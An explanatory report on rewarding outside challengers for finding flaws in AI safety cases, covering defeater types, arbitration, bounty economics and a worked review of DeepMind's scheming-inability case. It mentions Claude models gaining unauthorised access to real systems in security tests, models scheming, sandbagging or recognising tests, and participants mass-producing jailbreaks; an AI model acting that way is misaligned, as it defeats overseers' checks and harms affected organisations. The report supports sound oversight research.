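# Paying and rewarding challengers to find flaws in AI safety claims

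## What counts as a flaw in an AI safety claim, and why pay someone to find it?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish arguments that those systems are safe enough to use. The people who write these arguments usually work for the company that wants to release the system, so mistakes in its favour can go unnoticed. One remedy is to reward outsiders for finding them. Software companies already do this for security holes, and some scientists have tried it for errors in published research. Few such schemes exist for AI safety arguments.

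A safety claim is a developer's statement that a given AI system will not cause a given harm in a given use. A safety case argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use a system for a stated purpose without unacceptable risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, and the automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies.

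### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. In one branch of the template, the claim is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The evidence is that the model did not score above the apprentice level on a set of hacking puzzles, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string of characters. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is that the puzzles resemble the real work closely enough that a model which fails at them would be no help with a real attack.

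Specialists call this an inability argument because it rests on what the model cannot do, rather than on safeguards or the model's good behaviour. Developers relied largely on such arguments in 2024. The cyber version of the argument is now only an illustration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold.

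Real safety arguments are much longer than one branch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which in effect means that the company has thought of the routes to harm that matter. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes similar claims of completeness and leaves several as assumptions without evidence.

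### Three forms of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms, and the hacking example can illustrate each.

A challenger is a person or group outside the developer's safety team who looks for defeaters. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a challenger might give the model to twenty non-experts and find that they spot weaknesses as well as apprentices do. An undermining defeater discredits the evidence. The evaluators may have given the model no web browser, or given up after a few poor prompts, so that the score understates what the model can do. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if it is accurate. If the evaluators chose puzzles that the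 model happens to be bad at, a low score is weak evidence of what it can do with power grids.

The meaning of "undercutting" varies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use it for evidence that is too weak for the confidence required. They do so in *Assurance 2.0*, the method for building and testing safety cases that Barrett and colleagues follow. Checking what an objection targets is safer than relying on its label.

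Only a rebutting defeater suggests that the system is dangerous. Undermining and undercutting defeaters suggest that the developer has failed to show that the claim is true, though it may still be true. For example, in May 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also objected that the argument omitted the possibility that AI speeds up AI research a great deal before automating it completely.

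METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations supported the conclusion, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. So METR had found real flaws in the case for a conclusion it believed. Six months later, it came closer to a rebuttal in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

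How much damage one defeater does depends on how the argument fits together. Where a claim needs every one of its sub-claims to be true, and these are independent of each other, confidence in the claim is a product:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

Here C is the claim, the S terms are its sub-claims, and W is the assumption that the sub-claims together are enough. Barrett and colleagues applied this to the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave its three sub-claims confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, which give an overall confidence of 0.43 even if W is certain. They also found that a fragment with seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. In an argument like this, reasonable doubt about one component can be enough to defeat the whole argument.

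There are two reasons for some caution about the arithmetic. Barrett and colleagues point out that the result could be less severe when separate lines of evidence support the same claim. Practitioners also distrust such figures. Of 19 interviewed by earlier researchers, only one thought well of quantifying confidence. But the logical point does not depend on the numbers, because under Assurance 2.0 a defeater that stands leaves the claim it challenges, and every claim further up that depends on that claim, unsupported at best.

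### Why developers miss their own defeaters

Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning. Psychologists use the term for thinking that is steered by a motive, either to get the answer right or to arrive at a particular answer. A team that writes a case for its own company's model risks reasoning toward a particular answer, since its task is to show that the model is safe. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes, can then distort the case even if the team is honest. In the hacking example, it could lead the team to pick puzzles that are less likely to bring out the dangerous skill.

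The evidence for this in AI companies is indirect. Barrett and colleagues reason from general psychology and do not count the defeaters that developers miss. Closer evidence comes from software engineering. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports that testers tend to write more tests that confirm a program works as expected than tests that could make it fail, and that this habit leaves more defects in finished products.

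Commercial pressure pushes the same way, and people may give in to it knowingly. Goemans and colleagues list it among the defeaters to their own template, because a company that wants to release a model might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Barrett and colleagues give another example, in which a company cites a successful test of its emergency procedure for shutting down a model as evidence, but would not follow the procedure under real pressure.

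These habits do more harm because of how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that such cases tend to present a system as safe because the developer has found nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. Finding nothing wrong is weak evidence of safety if the developer didn't search thoroughly.

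This is a reason to search for flaws deliberately. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards of a critical system, which engineers look for routinely. Barrett and colleagues propose dividing the work as a courtroom does, where the defence lawyer argues for the client as strongly as possible and a prosecutor argues against. The safety team would attack its own case first, followed by colleagues elsewhere in the company and then third parties such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers. Challengers are biased too, but in the opposite direction to the developer, so their biases substantially correct the developer's.

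The analogy is incomplete because a court has a judge, whereas in this proposal the developer revises its own case after each round. There is also little evidence yet of how well the method works. Barrett and colleagues cite one case, in which an outside review of a missile defence system uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence in a safety case or only restore it to its previous level.

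Challengers should be paid because finding flaws takes skilled people's time. The review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) took six reviewers about a day a week over three months to examine a single published case. Most of the benefit of such work goes to the public and the developer, and critics who need to earn a living can find better-paid work.

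### Flaws in systems and flaws in arguments

Some flaws in AI systems are like security holes in software, in that another person can reproduce them by following written steps. One example of such a system flaw is a prompt that reliably gets a model to give instructions it should refuse. Reproducing a system flaw settles most disputes about whether it exists. An argument flaw is a fault in the reasoning or evidence for safety, and deciding whether it is real usually takes judgement.

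The hacking example contains both kinds of flaw. A computer can score whether the model recovered the hidden string, but two competent security experts may disagree about whether the puzzles are a fair stand-in for an attack on a power grid, and running the test again will not settle it. A challenger can sometimes turn a flaw that experts dispute into one that a test can confirm. For example, a challenger who complains that evaluators tested the model lazily can add better tools and produce a reproducible result in which the model crosses the threshold. This is much harder when the complaint is that a list of threats is incomplete, because the developer can reply that the missing threat the challenger names is far-fetched.

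Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's August report calls some dangers "very unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely", and no single demonstration contradicts "somewhat unlikely". Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' present claims about loss of control over AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence than test safety cases. This is a serious objection to paying for refutations, but a weaker one to paying for undermining defeaters, since showing that a survey or test is inadequate also shows what evidence is missing.

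Assessing a claim takes judgement even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published version had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Some flaws in an argument are easy to check. Anyone with Anthropic's survey responses could confirm the miscounted answer that METR reported in May. The doubt about whether such a survey can measure catastrophic risk at all matters much more, but it is harder to check because it rests on METR's expertise and its earlier research on similar surveys. A scheme that pays only for flaws that can be verified quickly will attract reports of miscounts rather than doubts like this one.

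How far experience from other fields applies to AI safety claims depends on this difference. Software bug bounties pay for security holes that can usually be reproduced, so they can show whether money attracts outsiders and how much work the outsiders' reports create. An arbiter, the person or body that decides whether a submitted flaw is valid and how serious it is, can learn less from them about handling disagreement among experts. Error-hunting in science is a closer match, because a finder may report either a wrong calculation or a doubtful interpretation. Auditing and credit rating depend on professional judgement throughout, and are mainly useful for showing what happens when the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer.

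### Ways to reward a challenger, and how they fail

Challengers can receive four kinds of reward. With pay per flaw, or a bounty, a challenger earns money only for a flaw that the arbiter accepts. A prize goes to the best entries in a contest, judged against each other or against a stated standard. Reputation is the credit a critic earns by publishing a sound refutation, which may lead to jobs, grants or influence. Independent funding pays critics from a source other than the developer under review, such as a foundation, a government or a compulsory charge on the whole industry.

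Paying challengers to find flaws can fail because it gives them reason to submit many weak objections or overstate how serious they are, which this report calls defeater inflation. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that reviewers document each defeater, or objection to a safety case, by recording its rationale, underlying assumptions and severity, and explaining any decision to dismiss it. This would make padding easier to spot, but someone would still have to read every objection.

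Another danger is collusion, in which a reviewer who depends on a developer for money or access may go easy on it, with or without an explicit bargain. This dependence can exist even when nobody has misbehaved. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, that it made no redactions, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

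Finally, a challenge can be correct and honest and still change nothing. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise, approving what an organisation has already decided to do. A file of accepted objections can end up the same way. Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. Those incentives discourage a developer from acting on a substantiated defeater (one that someone other than the challenger has judged correct and relevant to the conclusion) at the point where it has the most to lose by acting.

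## How would paying per proven flaw work, step by step?

As far as public records show, no AI developer or public body had tried paying challengers per defeater of a safety case by December 2026. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes bounties at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that pay for bad behaviour a challenger can demonstrate in a model or product. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they open a direct path to user harm and have discrete steps for fixing them, and a weak inference in a safety case usually meets neither condition.

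The closest precedent took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, paid people to show that the documentation of its language model OLMo was wrong. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. The organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could meet, so flaws were certain to exist. The event also tested parts of the design proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). Most of the other proposals below are untested.

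### Fixing the claim

The developer first publishes the claim it will pay people to attack, with its supporting argument and evidence. The main choice is how precisely to state the claim. McGregor and colleagues point out that nobody can show a violation of an intention the developer never stated. Cattell and colleagues want developers to state a system's purpose in measurable terms where they can. One of their examples is a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with over 100 devices. A similarly precise safety claim would specify the model version, the tools it can use, its users, the size of harm that counts, and the date the claim expires.

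A developer can answer almost any objection to a vague claim by reinterpreting the claim. An overly broad claim is easy to refute, but people may learn little from refuting it. At DEF CON, a policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to endorse using the model for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it invented, and the organisers amended the documentation to exclude that use. This made the claim more accurate but did not change the model. A scheme should therefore judge each submission against the claim as it stood on the day of submission. Otherwise, a developer could avoid paying for a flaw by editing the claim after the flaw was submitted.

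The developer also has to show which system the claim is about. Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that they are using the same system the company tested. Makers of operating systems handle a similar problem by giving each component a hash value, a short fingerprint that changes if the component does. Without such an identifier for AI systems, a developer could dismiss a valid finding by saying it applies to a different version.

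### Access and submission

Challengers who have only a published paper can attack its logic and its use of sources, but they have to guess much of what happened in the tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends letting trusted reviewers run evaluations themselves, read logs and watch the monitoring systems operate. If that is impossible, developers should at least supply detailed descriptions of the system, sample logs and examples of failures or near misses.

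Challengers can waste effort when they lack details about the system they are testing. At DEF CON, judges processing the reports discovered that the organisers had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with instructions to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. Participants did not know this, and many of their reports reflected this setting.

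Wider access makes leaks more likely, so a developer may want to admit only vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* warns that private bounties can pay people to keep quiet about dangers they would otherwise make public. A reasonable compromise would be to open the argument to everyone, show the confidential evidence to a smaller group, and let that group publish its conclusions.

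A standard form makes submissions easier to sort. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Longer forms speed up sorting but discourage people from submitting. *FLARE-AI*'s own form has six required fields and shows others only when earlier answers make them relevant.

A defeater submission needs to state the claim or step under attack, the evidence against it, and what happens to the conclusion if the challenger is right. It would also help to ask what evidence would answer the objection, because a challenger who cannot name any may have only a general worry. The DEF CON organisers gave participants little more than a three-part rubric covering significance, evidence and conflict with the documentation. The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage, and the most common reason was that a submission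 showed one instance of a known failure rather than a systematic flaw. Deposits and other filters could also reduce the judges' workload.

### The developer's reply

In the design by Cattell and colleagues, the developer first checks whether a report's examples show what the reporter claims, and then whether they violate the documentation. The developer can reject a report as out of scope or statistically unrepresentative, and the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

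Replies to defeaters are more complicated because many defeaters point to missing evidence that the developer may have. Suppose a challenger objects that nobody checked whether a test was too hard, and the developer produces an unpublished check. The conclusion still holds, but the challenger was right about the published case and got the developer to disclose new evidence. A scheme that pays nothing here would reward developers for withholding evidence. If the evidence is confidential, Cattell and colleagues would let the panel examine it and decide with the developer how much the challenger can see.

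The developer should also have a deadline to respond, since it could otherwise leave a damaging submission unanswered until after the model's release. *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, an essay proposing bounties for errors in machine-learning papers, suggests giving authors a set period to respond and publishing their reply as prominently as the criticism.

### Who should be the arbiter?

At DEF CON, the judging panel included people from the developer's own safety programme, who knew the system, could explain rejections face to face, and could correct the documentation on the spot. But a developer that judges objections to its own safety case has a conflict of interest, and a ruling against it could delay a release worth far more than any bounty. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports that workshop participants raised the same concern about companies that run their own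 bias bounties, and added that companies have little incentive to use what they learn. Cattell and colleagues argue that the developer should not have sole authority, especially when nobody else can verify the flaw.

Software security has some precedents for outside arbitration. MITRE, which manages the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, handles disputes that other bodies cannot settle, and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne have appeals or mediation procedures. *The case for a bug bounty in ML* proposes a new panel of three senior researchers for each claim, so that no one panel dominates. Recruiting these researchers for safety cases could be difficult, because many of the people who understand the evaluations work for a developer or might want to, and others are prominent critics of the industry.

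The developer could still review submissions first and immediately pay for any flaw it concedes, leaving the rest to the panel. But it might then concede trivial flaws and contest serious ones, hoping that challengers give up. To guard against this, the panel should independently recheck a sample of the developer's rejections.

Independent arbiters can still be inconsistent. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of software bug bounties, found preliminary evidence that nearly identical reports can receive different rulings, and that reporters with stronger reputations fare slightly better. Disputes about arguments leave more room for both problems than disputes about software bugs. A program could hide challengers' names from the panel, have each member grade a submission before discussing it, and publish past rulings as a guide.

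Arbiters also need to settle their rules before they start. The DEF CON judges first wanted evidence of systematic failure. They then added $50 payments for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws, and participants began mass-producing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated by the change but went on to produce systematic findings, and he earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. Changing the rules worked at a friendly event where judges could explain themselves in person, but challengers who had spent months on a safety case would have good reason to object to such a change.

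Judging flaw reports is slow even with clear rules. McGregor and colleagues call a flaw report "a scientific argument" and each ruling a small peer review. To limit the work, they gave a report full attention only after it had passed quicker checks. They could also consult legal experts at the event, and a panel judging flaws in a safety case might need specialists in biology, security or statistics.

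### What should "substantiated" require when there is nothing to reproduce?

Arbiters of existing bounties can usually test a claimed flaw. OpenAI requires safety flaws to be reproducible at least half the time, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) pays for prompts that defeat a biosafety challenge the company has set in advance, so the arbiter mostly has to check the answers. Arbiters have no comparable test to run when a challenger objects to an inference.

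The arbiter can start by separating the facts in a submission from the judgement. If a challenger says that a test suite is too narrow because most of its tests measure a single skill, a second person can count how many do. Whether the suite is too narrow for the claim is still a matter of judgement, but the parties at least agree on what they are arguing about.

How much a challenger should have to prove depends on the type of defeater. A challenger who says that a claim is false should provide evidence that it is false, but one who says that the evidence is inadequate should only have to show the inadequacy, because the developer undertook to show that the system is safe. If challengers had to prove that a model was dangerous, almost no objection to a test or an inference would qualify.

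Doubt alone should not be enough either, since someone can doubt anything. The aim of the Assurance 2.0 method is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. An arbiter could apply this standard by asking the challenger for a specific way the claim could be false even if the developer's evidence is exactly as reported. The challenger would also have to give some reason to think this happens in practice, such as a precedent or an experiment on a similar model.

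An arbiter could apply the standard without requiring a number, by asking how much more they would expect each piece of evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked this question and answered it in words such as "moderate" and "weak", because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did this found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the results were not directly useful.

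Some objections are sound but apply almost everywhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that employees who keep using an AI agent may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways. It rates this objection as highly severe and says better evidence or arguments can't resolve it. A challenger could submit it against nearly every deployment of an AI agent. A sensible arbiter would pay for it at most once, then record it as a limitation that every developer has to address.

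When experts still disagree, the arbiter should be able to rule the defeater unresolved and publish the reasons on both sides. Part payment seems fair in such cases, because without it challengers would avoid disputed questions of judgement.

### Severity, payment and publication

The arbiter must also decide how serious a substantiated defeater is, which depends on the rest of the argument. Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and graded the severity of 18 defeaters to it. One was that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. They rated this highly severe for the part of the case that relies on the model being incapable of harm, and inapplicable to the parts that rely on monitoring and other controls.

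In safety cases, it is hard to set prices by type of flaw, because the same flaw can be fatal to one argument and harmless in another. The arbiter therefore has to price each flaw by its effect on the conclusion. *The case for a bug bounty in ML* suggests a scale from about $5,000 for test data that leaked into a model's training data to around $50,000 for a fabricated comparison. Such a scale may suit papers that mostly report one headline result.

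The money should be set aside before submissions open, so that payment does not depend on the developer's willingness to pay after an embarrassing ruling. The scheme also needs a rule for duplicate reports. Paying only the first person to report a flaw encourages hasty submissions, while paying everyone encourages copying. Splitting one bounty according to what each submission added would be fairer but would give the arbiter more work.

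The published record should include the finding, the developer's reply, the ruling and any change to the claim or system. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a hole before they disclose it, because the details could help an attacker. A flaw in a safety argument is less likely to contain such details, and a 90-day delay could keep the flaw from the public until after the model's release. The default should therefore be prompt publication, except for details that would help someone cause harm.

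### The April 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what a challenger's work on a real safety case involves, although nobody paid the reviewers per flaw. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

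1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Tests showed that the model lacked at least one of these.

If the first step is right, lacking either ability would be enough to make the model safe in this respect. The five tests of stealth and the eleven tests of situational awareness therefore supported the conclusion separately.

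The six reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. They then checked the case's scope and structure, traced ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. They also drew up their own description of the deployed system, with eleven components including memory, tools and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind's conclusion did not follow.

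The reviewers listed 20 defeaters in checking the argument step by step. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. Their review did not show that the model was dangerous. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

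Barrett and colleagues later went further, arguing that the case was really about control because it assumed that people would oversee the model. Customers who buy the model don't get DeepMind's oversight with it. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that arguments from inability will keep working for the most capable systems.

The reviewers had noted many of their eventual criticisms as doubts on first reading, but they took much longer to develop those doubts into defeaters that could persuade someone else. A bounty for the first person to name a flaw would not pay for that slower work.

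### Grading five of the findings

Five findings from the review show how much the payment rule matters.

- **Undefined harm.** DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". The reviewers supplied their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- **Counterexamples on oversight.** DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither involved skilled concealment.
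- **Narrow tests.** Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness turned on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers had four further complaints about the suite, including that most tests covered only one session.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** DeepMind had no evidence that the model was not doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers listed this once for each ability.
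- **Notation.** The case departed in seven ways from the rules of the notation for drawing such arguments. For example, it attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why the evidence supported them.

The payments below are invented examples, and no arbiter issued these grades. Paying by count gives $3,000 for each listed fault. Paying by effect gives $24,000 for a flaw that undermines both lines of support, $10,000 for one that undermines a single line, $3,000 for wording that the developer must fix before anyone can judge the claim, and $1,000 for a fault that can be fixed without changing how well the conclusion is supported. The total is $48,000 under either method.

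| Finding | Faults listed | Pay by count | Effect on the conclusion | Pay by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | 7 | $21,000 | Little, once repaired | $1,000 |
| Narrow tests | 5 | $15,000 | Undermines the situational awareness line | $10,000 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 2 | $6,000 | Undermines both lines | $24,000 |
| Undefined harm | 1 | $3,000 | Leaves the claim impossible to judge | $3,000 |
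| Counterexamples on oversight | 1 | $3,000 | Undermines the stealth line | $10,000 |

The notation faults earn the most if challengers are paid by count and the least if they are paid by effect. Paying by count also pays twice for one flaw, since the undefined terms among the notation faults include "severe harm". However, one notation fault deserves more than its share of $1,000. The argument rests on either of two claims being true, which the notation's guidance discourages. The reviewers also objected to this argument on its merits, because they thought a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm. A challenger who submitted that objection as a separate defeater could reasonably ask for $24,000.

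When payment depends on effect, deliberate underperformance earns the most because it casts doubt on low scores for both abilities. An arbiter who thought it far-fetched for this model would grade it lower. DeepMind had also acknowledged this problem and eight of the other defeaters on the reviewers' list of 20. If a scheme did not pay for acknowledged doubts, the most damaging finding here would earn nothing, and developers could protect themselves by listing every doubt they could think of. If it paid for them without conditions, challengers could copy the developer's list. The better rule is to pay for showing that the developer has not answered the doubt. The reviewers showed this by pointing out that DeepMind had neither argued that underperformance could be ruled out nor used any technique to prevent it.

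How much the counterexamples matter depends on the missing definition. Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, whereas the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents rather than scheming. But its assumption was about what ordinary oversight prevents, and if a harmful change can get past that oversight by accident, a deliberate one might too.

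The counterexamples and the narrow tests are also worth more together than apart. Each undermines only one of the two lines of support, so each earns $10,000. Together they leave the conclusion with as little support as the $24,000 finding does. If different challengers submitted them, an arbiter who graded submissions as they arrived might treat the first as a partial flaw and the second as fatal, just because of the order. Grading all submissions together after they close would avoid this.

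## Does economic theory favour paying for flaws over paying for time?

The highest payment in the worked example was $24,000, for a flaw that undermined both lines of support. But by then the reviewers had already done the work. A challenger who is deciding whether to start doesn't know whether the claim has a flaw at all. In the simplest economic model, the challenger searches only if the expected payment exceeds the cost:

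p × q × B > c

Here p is the chance that the claim has a flaw worth paying for, q is the chance that this challenger finds it if it exists, B is the bounty, and c is the cost of searching. The model assumes that challengers care only about money, don't mind risk, and trust the arbiter to accept a real flaw.

Suppose that p is 50%, q is 10% and a search costs $20,000. The probabilities are invented, but the cost is based on about $1,500 a day for thirteen days, roughly the time each reviewer spent on DeepMind's safety case. One search in twenty earns the bounty, so the bounty has to be at least $400,000. If the arbiter wrongly rejects three in ten real flaws, the minimum rises to about $571,000.

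The break-even bounty also rises as a flaw becomes less likely, reaching $4 million when the chance of one is 5%. A careful developer therefore has to offer a larger bounty than a careless one to get its work checked, although it will pay out less often.

The challenger's own estimate of q also matters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which higher pay led online workers to do better work if they believed that effort affected the result. Challengers who think finding a flaw is mostly luck may not respond to a larger bounty.

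### Competition and easy flaws

Suppose that five people search independently and the scheme pays only the first to report the flaw. If the flaw exists, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each searcher is equally likely to be first, so each has about an 8.2% chance of being paid if the flaw exists. Since the flaw exists only half the time, each searcher's overall chance of being paid is about 4.1%, and the break-even bounty is now about $488,000.

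At that price the sponsor pays $100,000 on average, the same as the cost of five searches, so a bounty is no cheaper than a fee. With a bounty, the sponsor doesn't have to check who worked, but each searcher has a 96% chance of losing $20,000. People who can't afford that loss will stay away or want more than the break-even price.

Bounties also push searchers toward easier flaws. Suppose the claim may also contain an easier flaw, equally serious and equally likely to exist, which a searcher has a 50% chance of finding for the same $20,000. A lone searcher would look for it if the bounty were above $80,000. An arbiter who prices flaws by their effect on the conclusion would set the same bounty for both, say $200,000. At that price, four people could profitably look for the easier flaw, and nobody would look for the harder one. Even if both bounties were $410,000, nine people would look for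 the easier flaw before a tenth could expect to earn slightly more by looking for the harder one.

The sponsor could pay more for flaws that are harder to find, but it can't easily tell which those are. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) attributes one solution to the researcher Ozment, a bounty that starts low and rises steadily until someone claims it. Easy flaws then earn less than hard ones. A searcher might withhold a finding while the price rises, but would risk someone else claiming it first. A rising bounty seems better suited to software that stays in use for years than to a safety case that a developer needs to settle before a release.

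### What does an unclaimed bounty prove?

If nobody claims a bounty, the developer may want to cite this as evidence that its claim is sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it is worth. After n independent searches that find nothing, the probability of a flaw is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

If all five searchers find nothing, the probability falls only from 50% to about 37%. Lowering it to 5% would take 28 fruitless searches and cost $560,000. These figures assume that the searchers have different blind spots. If all five use the same method, their searches may provide little more evidence than a single search, which lowers the probability only to 47%.

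If nobody searched, the probability of a flaw doesn't fall, and outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone did. Someone who thinks it equally likely that all five searched and that none did should put the probability at about 44%. Experts may have stayed away because they already thought the claim was sound, which would be some evidence for it, but to outsiders this looks the same as experts staying away because the bounty was too small.

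Failed searches also discourage further ones. If others learn that one person has searched and found nothing, the next searcher needs a bounty of about $422,000 to break even, so a bounty fixed at $400,000 would attract nobody after the first failure. After five failures, the break-even bounty is about $539,000. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, argue more generally that to keep investigators searching, the reward has to reflect the lower chance of success after a failure.

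A base fee in return for proof of effort solves part of the problem. If five people each receive $20,000 and hand over their logs, test results and a list of the steps they examined, everyone can see that five searches took place. A fee without proof would not help, because a challenger could take the money and do nothing.

However, records can't show how hard someone thought. Suppose records can verify $15,000 of the cost of each search, and the other $5,000 is for careful thought, without which the search would find nothing. A fee can cover the $15,000, so the bounty only has to make the thinking worthwhile, which takes about $122,000 with five searchers.

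### Two partisans or one neutral investigator?

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a sponsor that pays fees a reason to hire two partisans rather than one neutral investigator who looks for evidence on both sides. In the model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a decision-maker chooses between two opposed options or keeps the status quo. Evidence may exist for either option. Nobody can verify how hard an investigator looked, and a contract can't refer to the evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision.

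Under these rules, a neutral investigator who has evidence for one side can lose money by finding evidence for the other. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place, just as finding nothing would. Partisans don't have this problem, because each looks for evidence on only one side and is paid only if that side wins.

The difference in cost can be large. Suppose that searching one side costs $20,000 and finds evidence 30% of the time. Each partisan wins 21% of the time and must be paid about $95,000 per win to make searching worthwhile. Together, the two partisans cost $40,000 on average, which is the cost of the two searches. A neutral investigator would need an expected payment of about $70,000 to make searching both sides worthwhile. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no payment based on the decision would persuade a neutral investigator to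 search both sides.

For safety claims, the partisans' cost advantage over a neutral investigator depends on how easily evidence can be found on each side. If each search succeeds only 5% of the time, findings rarely cancel out, and a neutral investigator costs about $42,000. But support for a safety claim is probably easier to find than a flaw in it. With a 50% chance of finding support and a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the neutral investigator costs about $64,000, compared with $40,000 for the partisans.

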